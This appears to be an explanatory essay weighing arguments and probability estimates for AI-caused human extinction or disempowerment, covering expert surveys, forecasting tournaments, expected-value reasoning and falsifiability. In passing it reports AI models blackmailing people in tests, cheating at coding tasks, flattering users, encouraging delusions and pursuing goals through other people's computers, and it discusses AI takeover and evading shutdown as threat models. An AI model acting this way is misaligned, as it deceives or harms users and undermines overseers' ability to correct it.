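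There are also many species that humans have not wiped out. We have tried to get rid of rats for centuries, with little success. Chimpanzees are endangered but still exist, and their survival depends on human decisions in which they have no say. Richards and colleagues expect AI and humans to develop a mutually beneficial relationship, but farmers and horses had one too, until tractors replaced the horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses did not die out, partly because some people are fond of them.

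These examples fit disempowerment much better than extinction. Humans are also harder to wipe out than dodos were because, like rats, we live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

### Two arguments from ignorance

Much of the debate about premise 5 comes down to what people cannot imagine. Some critics conclude that AI would not kill everyone because they cannot see how it would. Their incredulity is understandable, but it is not an argument against the premise. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Los Angeles Times that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and unsound. Pinker begins his November 2026 essay by quoting *AI 2027*'s account of the killings under the heading "Really? Really?".

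Failing to think of a method is some evidence that none exists, and the evidence is stronger if the search was better. Suppose we initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that a workable method exists. If a search would find such a method 60 per cent of the time, a failed search should lower our estimate to about 29 per cent, because 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29. If it would find one only 10 per cent of the time, our estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent. RAND's search was far better than a columnist's casual dismissal, but its team looked at three threats that people already knew about, and a similar team in 1900 would not have considered nuclear weapons.

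People who believe AI could cause extinction argue that a superintelligence would find a way we cannot imagine. The Existential Risk Observatory criticizes RAND for trying to work out how something vastly smarter than its researchers would think, and for giving no reason why AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND considered. Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic started the dispute of autumn 2026, admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". *AI 2027* compares the problem to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

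The comparison with chess is fair up to a point. You can be confident that a grandmaster will beat you without knowing which moves she will play, but that confidence is based on countless games between strong and weak players, and on both sides starting with the same pieces. A grandmaster who has only her king left cannot checkmate anyone. To predict that a superintelligence would win, we need to know what it controls, what it depends on and who is defending against it. Without that knowledge, "it would find a way" can support any conclusion, including that a friendly superintelligence would save us in some way we can't imagine.

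*AI 2027* partly accepts this. It says the project would have lost much of its value if the scenario had merely claimed that the AI would be intelligent enough to find a way to win, so it describes a specific way that other people can criticize. We should leave some probability for methods that nobody has thought of, but our ignorance of those methods is no reason to be nearly certain that one of them would work.

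### Losing control without a takeover

Humanity could also suffer an existential catastrophe without any AI seizing power. Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls one version of this *accumulative risk*, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer survive a shock it would once have absorbed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the harms Kasirzadeh has in mind, which include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption. These harms make one another worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of news would find it harder to organize them after an attack on its power grid. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single AI has to cause the collapse.

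Even some critics of extinction warnings find this idea useful. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of chatbots, which speed up the decline of journalism by sending far fewer readers to news sites than search engines did. The evidence is much better for this kind of erosion than for the irreversible collapse at the end of Kasirzadeh's scenario. Societies have often declined, but others have usually replaced them.

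Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a different process, in which the economy might thrive while people lose control of it. They argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. A company that needs workers and customers has to give people some of what they want. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up around 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent.

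If AI does the work more cheaply, that reason disappears. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that do not. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to listen to its citizens. People might try to protect their position through politics, but the companies that gain from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politics too. All of this could happen without an AI deceiving anyone or pursuing a secret goal, and Kulveit and colleagues say that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it. The objections to premise 2 therefore do little to weaken their argument, which also does not depend on fast progress.

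Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, only one of which leads naturally to extinction. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford food. Kulveit and colleagues say that permanent disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because human life takes substantial resources. This is the weakest part of their case. Some oil-rich monarchies already depend little on taxes from their citizens, and tend to give citizens generous benefits but very little say in government. That looks like relative disempowerment. For it to lead to extinction, the governments or machines in charge would have to stop paying the benefits everywhere.

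Jedlička objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. People who expect to lose their livelihoods usually resist by forming movements, winning elections and sometimes starting revolutions. Expecting a disaster can also change what happens, as a rumour about a bank can start a run on it. He thinks the largest disruptions might come from conflict over AI before the most advanced systems arrive. Local campaigns that have stopped American data centres are a small example of such resistance.

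He is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely. But resistance may not help, since a conflict between countries could speed up automation, as it does in *AI 2027*. And workers have often won disputes by threatening to stop work, which is a much weaker threat when a machine can do the job.

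## Putting a probability on extinction

None of the five premises is certain or plainly false. Proponents usually infer that extinction is fairly likely, and many give a probability. In September 2026 the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, about a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he called that "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

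Some estimates are much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the probability at about 50 per cent, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 per cent within three years. But Irving gave no date, and Williams assumed that nobody would regulate AI or coordinate a slowdown, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. Such details are easily lost. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent covers the next ten years, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which ends some six years sooner.

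Any p(doom) also depends on what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimists may give low numbers because they expect governments to step in. If so, their low numbers don't show that government action is unnecessary.

### Frequencies, models and judgement

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: from past frequencies, from a model, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

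Frequencies work well for car insurance because insurers have records of many similar drivers, but nobody has records of similar extinctions. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but we can't learn much from these about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, says a trend line through those deaths would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would cover only the kind of AI that exists now.

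A good model can sometimes make up for missing records. No asteroid has ever destroyed a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, using physics to estimate how much damage an asteroid of a given size would do. For AI, nobody has an equation that connects computing power to loss of control. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption could at most help them estimate when such AI might arrive, not what it would do.

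The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave in a large forecasting tournament and found much the same speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe us out by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because we wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

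Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usual ways of scoring forecasts hardly penalize people who exaggerate tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

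This estimate overstates the difficulty because it assumes that the two people forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand would be enough, and a patient organizer could manage that. However, the test would only show who is good at predicting events like rare earthquakes and bank failures, and AI might be nothing like them.

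Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right that nobody can properly justify a specific number. But governments still have to decide what to do, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small enough to ignore. That is also an estimate, and we can't justify 0.001 per cent any more than we can justify 10 per cent. One reader asked in the comments how they could call the forecasts unreliable and also say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer a similar worry in a footnote, saying that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates. That is a reasonable rule for a democracy, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

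A further problem with arguments for a tiny probability is that they may be wrong. Suppose someone's reasoning implies that the risk is one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the reasoning is worthless and the real risk is 5 per cent. The overall risk is then about 0.05 per cent, or 500 times the original figure.

We may not need a precise number. A doctoral researcher, commenting on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, suggests starting with a particular decision and working out how high the risk would have to be to change it. If a safety test would be worth running even at a risk of 0.1 per cent, its supporters don't need to settle whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, likewise recommends ways of handling uncertainty that don't require experts to give a probability.

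### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Many people try to discipline their judgement by breaking the question into parts. The answer then depends heavily on how they break it up.

If extinction requires six things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the overall probability is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it falls to 1.6 per cent. If there are instead four independent routes to extinction, each with a 5 per cent chance, the probability that at least one leads to extinction is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. A person can therefore easily reach a low estimate by listing required steps, or a high one by listing alternative routes, without learning anything new about AI.

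The first mistake is to multiply steps as if they were independent. Suppose AI is either hard or easy to control, and we think the two are equally likely. If it is hard, each of the six steps has a 90 per cent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each step therefore has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6 per cent. But the steps tend to happen together, so the right answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27 per cent.

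The second is to split an argument into so many steps that the product of their probabilities is tiny. Most people are reluctant to say they are 99 per cent sure of anything, so each extra step lowers the product. Someone who gives every step 80 per cent will get 26 per cent with six steps and 7 per cent with twelve, even if the twelve describe exactly the same events. In August 2015 the political forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, but a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is more likely than before to clear the fourth.

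People who count routes can make the opposite mistake, overestimating the risk by treating the routes as independent. Suppose the four routes are a pandemic, a nuclear war, poisoned air and armed drones, and that each would require an AI that had escaped human control and wanted us dead. If the chance of such an AI is 10 per cent, and each method would then independently work half the time, each route has a 5 per cent chance. The combined chance is 10 per cent × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 9.4 per cent, which is about half of what we get by treating the four routes as independent. Adding more methods could never raise the total above 10 per cent, because they all depend on the same AI.

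Carlsmith's estimate shows how this works with a real argument. It avoids the first mistake because the probability of each of its six premises is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant kind of AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
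| Safe systems are much harder to build than flawed but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power with serious effects | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2021 he rounded the result to 5 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. Small adjustments can produce a change of that size. If we increase each of the first five numbers by 15 per cent of itself, so that 65 becomes about 75 and 40 becomes 46, the total doubles. Few people could credibly claim to know the difference between a 40 per cent chance and a 46 per cent one. But it would take much larger changes to bring the total down to one in a million, and a critic who argues for a total that low has to say which premise is nearly impossible.

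Carlsmith's 10 per cent estimate covers only AI takeover, so it leaves out extinction caused by, say, a dictator who uses AI to design a weapon. It is also an estimate of permanent disempowerment, so to get a probability of extinction we would have to multiply it by the chance that disempowerment leads to extinction. If only one AI takeover in five would kill everyone, the 10 per cent becomes 2 per cent. People who quote his estimate as a probability of extinction skip this multiplication, which is important because premise 5 has the weakest support of the five premises.

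An overall figure also depends on how we average. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates treats each step as uncertain over a wide range. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 per cent, and he thinks we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent. He favours the geometric mean, which gives low values a lot of weight. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The geometric mean is 1 per cent, but our overall chance of disaster is the ordinary average, just over 5 per cent, because there is an even chance that we face the 10 per cent risk. So 1.6 per cent could be too low even if Bates is right that we are probably in a fairly safe world.

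### Surveys of AI researchers

One person's guess is fragile, but a survey can collect thousands. Grace's group, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

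The main question asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers a year earlier, and that the 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The median doubled while the mean hardly changed. People tend to give round numbers, and when many answers are exactly 5 or 10, a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

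Newspapers often report these survey answers as probabilities of extinction, but the question also covers permanent disempowerment. A researcher who gave permanent disempowerment a 10 per cent chance and thought extinction practically impossible would answer 10 per cent. We can't tell from the survey how many respondents think like that.

The wording also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the previous survey, includes a narrower version of the question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way the broader outcome could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader question. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome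 easier to imagine.

Forecasts of when AI will arrive have a similar problem. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. If rewording a question can move an answer by 56 years, we shouldn't make much of the difference between a 5 and a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

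Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea. The objection has some merit, since few people have a probability in mind before they are asked for one. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided the problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that they asked "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted the answers by hand. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

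That doesn't contradict AI Impacts, because someone can think AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and still worry more about its other effects. According to Portfolio, 83 per cent of AI Impacts' own respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI makes false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Only about one in ten researchers replied, and those who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, defends the method, and her team's checks on the 2023 survey found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. These checks are useful but can't rule out bias, because the team could compare people by things like career stage but not by the opinions of those who never answered. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, where the audience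 had chosen to attend, the median answer to a similar question was about 50 per cent. AI Impacts' respondents are clearly far less self-selected than that audience. The survey may even miss some of the most worried people, since leading AI companies now publish less at the venues it draws from.

The spread of answers may be more informative than the median. A quarter of the researchers said 1 per cent or less, and another quarter said 25 per cent or more. Hanania concludes that outsiders can't defer to the experts on this question because they disagree with each other. The survey is good evidence that worry about AI extends well beyond a few people at Anthropic, but it is a poor guide to how likely extinction is.

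### Superforecasters and AI experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a more demanding exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought AI experts and superforecasters together for several months and paid them for persuading one another. It asked only about extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave a probability of 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as much. Estimates also varied within each group. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less.

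Narayanan and Kapoor say that if we trust either group, it should be the superforecasters, because training in forecasting has generally beaten knowledge of the subject. However, superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics whose answers were known within a year or so. They had no comparable practice with new technologies that might take decades to arrive, and both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The experts had their own bias, since people who think AI will change the world are more likely to choose a career in it. We have no good way to tell which problem is worse.

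The same participants gave much higher probabilities for an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert said 12 per cent and the median superforecaster said 2.13 per cent. Both groups therefore thought most such catastrophes would leave survivors, which is consistent with the RAND team's findings.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a regular panel, which it surveyed in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. "Slowly" meant that AI remained a capable assistant, and "rapidly" meant that it could match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Much of the disagreement about the danger may therefore be about premises 1 and 3.

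Other studies count much smaller harms as catastrophes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to each have more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the definition included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

The best-known estimates look less contradictory once we compare what they measure.

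| Who gave the estimate | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction alone | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction alone | 2100 | 3% |
| Hubinger | Extinction alone | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Irving | Extinction alone | None stated | About 50% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None stated | 10% |
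| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | 2070 | More than 10% |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 10% |

The group estimates in the table are medians. Some real disagreement remains. A sudden disaster that killed everyone would also kill more than a tenth of humanity, so no one can consistently think extinction more likely than the lesser disaster of losing more than a tenth. The 2026 panel's median probability for the lesser disaster by 2050 was 5 per cent, even with rapid progress. Hubinger gives at least twice that probability to everyone dying, in well under half the time. He may know something the panel doesn't, but we can't check that from his number alone.

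Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction, and survival until 2100 would not refute an estimate of 10 per cent. But the two sides could still make different predictions about earlier events, and the institute tried to find some.

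It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Existential catastrophe included an unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Both groups spent weeks reading and discussing the arguments, and neither moved much towards the other. They then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

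Much of the disagreement between the two groups came from general views about how the world works, such as how quickly it can change and how far to trust a theoretical argument about something that has never happened. They had mostly understood each other, and they weren't waiting for the same evidence to settle the question. Their forecasts for the distant future were much closer. Asked how likely AI was to do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, the sceptics said 30 per cent and the worried group said 40.

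## From a small probability to drastic policy

The sceptics' median estimate for this century is 0.12 per cent. Most people would ignore a 0.12 per cent chance of rain, but not the same chance that their parachute would fail. A probability therefore cannot justify a policy without considering what is at stake and how much difference the policy would make.

### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

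The usual way to combine probabilities with stakes is to calculate the *expected value*, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 1 per cent chance of losing a £300,000 house has an expected cost of £3,000, so full insurance for £500 would be a bargain. A small risk can therefore justify a large expense, but the method has a well-known problem.

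In 2007 Yudkowsky named the problem *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes belief in God the best bet. Suppose an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a quadrillion people in another universe if you refuse. If you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance he is telling the truth, the expected number of deaths from refusing is still 1,000, so apparently you should hand over the wallet. If you trust him even less, he can name a bigger number. Anyone who reasoned this way would always act on the most extreme threat available.

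People who dismiss the risk from AI sometimes call it a Pascal's mugging, but that label only fits arguments that rely on a huge number of future lives to make up for a tiny probability, such as one in a trillion. A 5 per cent risk is not tiny. If each of the roughly 100,000 commercial flights a day had a 5 per cent chance of crashing, about 5,000 would crash every day and nobody would fly. The 5 per cent estimate for AI may be badly wrong, but critics who think so should argue against the estimate itself.

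No exact probability separates an ordinary risk from a Pascal's mugging. The chance of a fatal accident on an airline flight is far below one in 100,000, and regulators rightly work to reduce it. They can estimate that chance from crash records, whereas the only reason to give the mugger's claim any probability is that you cannot rule it out.

The mugging can also arise with a single action. Even if the risk is 5 per cent, one donation might lower the probability of extinction by only one in a billion. That is less worrying than it sounds, because a million such donations would together lower it by 0.1 percentage points, much as individual votes add up to an election result. A single government decision could make a much larger difference.

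### What it is worth to survive a century

Some philosophers think that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than relieving poverty or disease, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Derek Parfit thought that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99 per cent of people. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that under many assumptions, the higher the risk of extinction, the less valuable it is to reduce it, though the opposite seems natural.

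His simplest model gives every century the same extinction risk *r* and gives each century that humanity survives the same value *v*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, this comes to only 4*v*, because humanity would survive four more centuries on average. At 0.1 per cent it is 999*v*.

Now suppose we can halve the risk for this century only. If the risk is 20 per cent, surviving this century is worth 5*v*, because we get this century and an average of four more. Halving the risk raises our chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 per cent of 5*v*, or half of *v*. If the risk is 2 per cent, surviving is worth 50*v*, but halving the risk raises our chance by only 1 percentage point, which is again worth half of *v*. Halving a higher risk raises our chance of survival by more,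 but the future we can expect is proportionally shorter, so the benefit is the same.

The same percentage-point cut in risk is worth less when the starting risk is higher. Cutting the risk from 20 to 19 per cent is worth 0.05*v*, while cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent is worth ten times as much. Making the reduction permanent doesn't help much. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only about 0.56*v*. Thorstad also considers a future in which each century is better than the last. This raises the value of reducing risk, but far more for people who think the risk is low.

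If the risk is high now, reducing it has enormous value only if the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which he calls the *time of perils* hypothesis. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if that risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
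|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the cut in risk is worth no more than if the danger were permanent. Thorstad gives the example of a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, she should do everything she can to stay safe. If it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy herself.

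Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall unconvincing. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they give few details. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they eventually do on pollution. He replies that the main risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that each country tends to leave others to pay for global safety.

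However, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting the world under a single authority able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission for our purposes. The danger from AI might also be greatest in the first few decades of superintelligence, and much lower once people have learned to build it safely or stopped building it.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. If getting through this century gave us even a 1 per cent chance of lasting those ten million centuries, it would be worth at least 100,000*v*, and halving a 20 per cent risk would be worth at least 10,000*v*. Thorstad's calculation is therefore an objection to people who are sure that the risk will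 stay high. He shows that the arguments for a safe future are weak, but their conclusion could still have a 1 per cent chance of being true.

### Expected deaths among people alive now

The case for taking extinction seriously does not depend on any of this. There are about 8 billion people, so a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent means about 30 million. Thorstad can accept this, since *v* is the value of a century of human life and even half of that is a lot. He concludes that reducing existential risk may be valuable, "but perhaps not astronomically so".

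A large number of expected deaths doesn't automatically justify a drastic policy. The policy's benefit depends on how much of the risk it removes. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, cutting its probability from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent prevents 8 million expected deaths, not 80 million. The policy may also cause deaths. About 60 million people die every year, so if it delayed AI by ten years, and AI would have prevented 2 per cent of deaths in that time, the delay would lead to 12 million deaths. The percentages and the length of the delay are invented, but they show that an expected-value calculation can come out for or against a policy even when the threat is extinction. Supporters of drastic measures have to estimate what those measures would achieve as well as how bad extinction would be.

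### Can anyone test the argument?

Estimates like these are worth little if no evidence could correct them. A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be wrong, and critics say the extinction claim fails this test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and their essay begins by acknowledging that their own critics think their work will destroy the world.

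Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, since demanding evidence from an actual superintelligence would be unreasonable. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than to science. They say that the two offer parables and an analogy with evolution instead of such a theory, did not foresee that language models would be so easy to make friendly, and explain each new observation only after the fact.

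Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence that AI has "alien" drives. Models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding, flattered users and encouraged their delusions, and xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are all recognizably human, and rare. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers that GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals that told users to post about it on Reddit, which people don't normally do.

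Barnett and colleagues have found a weakness in the book's argument, but whether the behaviour is alien matters less than either side suggests, because a theory of dangerous AI does not have to assume alien minds. As S.K. also points out, people with ordinary human drives supported the Nazis. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that a single superintelligent human would be dangerous too, simply because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's.

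Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies train them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues are more convincing here than in their previous argument. They reply that we could say the same of anyone. Someone who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence we should assume she is being kind.

We know a lot about colleagues, though, and very little about superintelligence. A chatbot's good behaviour is more like an applicant's good manners at a job interview, which are weak evidence of how the applicant will behave when left alone with the till. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore give good behaviour less weight than bad behaviour, but they must give it some. If catching a model in a plot would make their theory more likely, looking hard for plots and finding none must make it less likely.

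S.K. replies that no current model could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. A forum commenter argues more broadly that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument can still give us reason to worry before then. He also complains that when researchers produce the behaviour in a test, people dismiss the test as artificial. These are fair replies to anyone who thinks a lack of evidence today proves that AI will be safe. But if they are right, the most important part of the theory is hard to test in advance.

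A lack of testable predictions matters much more for someone who is nearly certain of extinction than for someone who thinks it has a 5 per cent chance. An astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth can tell us where to look for it next month. If she could not, we might still pay for a better telescope, but we shouldn't move everyone underground. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the outcome, so we can reasonably expect them to predict some surprising events along the way. The essay weakens the case for their confidence far more than the case for taking the risk seriously.

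We should also ask the optimists what observation would make them give up their view. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which people can find problems and fix them. They compare an AI at such a stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. As evidence, they say that OpenAI's models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But they don't say what would change their minds. An obvious candidate would be a series of models that became harder to control as they became more capable, despite serious efforts to correct them.

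Both sides can explain the attack on Hugging Face, which came eight months after the essay, so it did not settle the disagreement. Barnett and colleagues had listed cheating for rewards among the most plausible risks, and Yudkowsky's supporters can point out that the agents pursued their goal through other people's computers.

Some observations could change the worried side's views. S.K. quotes *AI 2027*'s admission that its story would be more optimistic if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English, because people could then spot misalignment more easily. Within a few years, researchers may be able to check whether those AIs reason this way. S.K. also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would fail if tests on weaker systems were enough to make stronger ones safe.

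Betting is another way to make people commit themselves, but bets about extinction are awkward because nobody could collect if it happened. In the forum discussion, a sceptic and a worried reader considered a bet in which the sceptic would pay $1,000 immediately and get back more in 2035 if life went on as normal. The sceptic put the chance of not being repaid for ordinary reasons at around 25 per cent, and the chance of human extinction this century at much less than 1 per cent. The terms he could accept therefore depended more on his trust in a stranger than on his views about AI.

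### The burden of proof

If evidence can't settle the question soon, each side wants the other to bear the burden of proof. Pinker, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, complains that the pessimistic argument is a chain of dubious assumptions and "exponentiates our ignorance" with each link. That is a reason to doubt any long argument, including an optimistic one. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47.

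Some very low estimates are no better supported. The sceptic who discussed the bet gives a probability below 0.001 per cent that, within ten years, one AI agent will have more power than all humans and other AI agents combined. He calls this figure "just a guess".

Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, which puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, has a parallel in criminal courts. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The same reasoning sets a much lower threshold for responding to a smoke alarm. If staying in a burning building is a thousand times as bad as leaving a safe one, people should leave if the probability of fire is above about 0.1 per cent.

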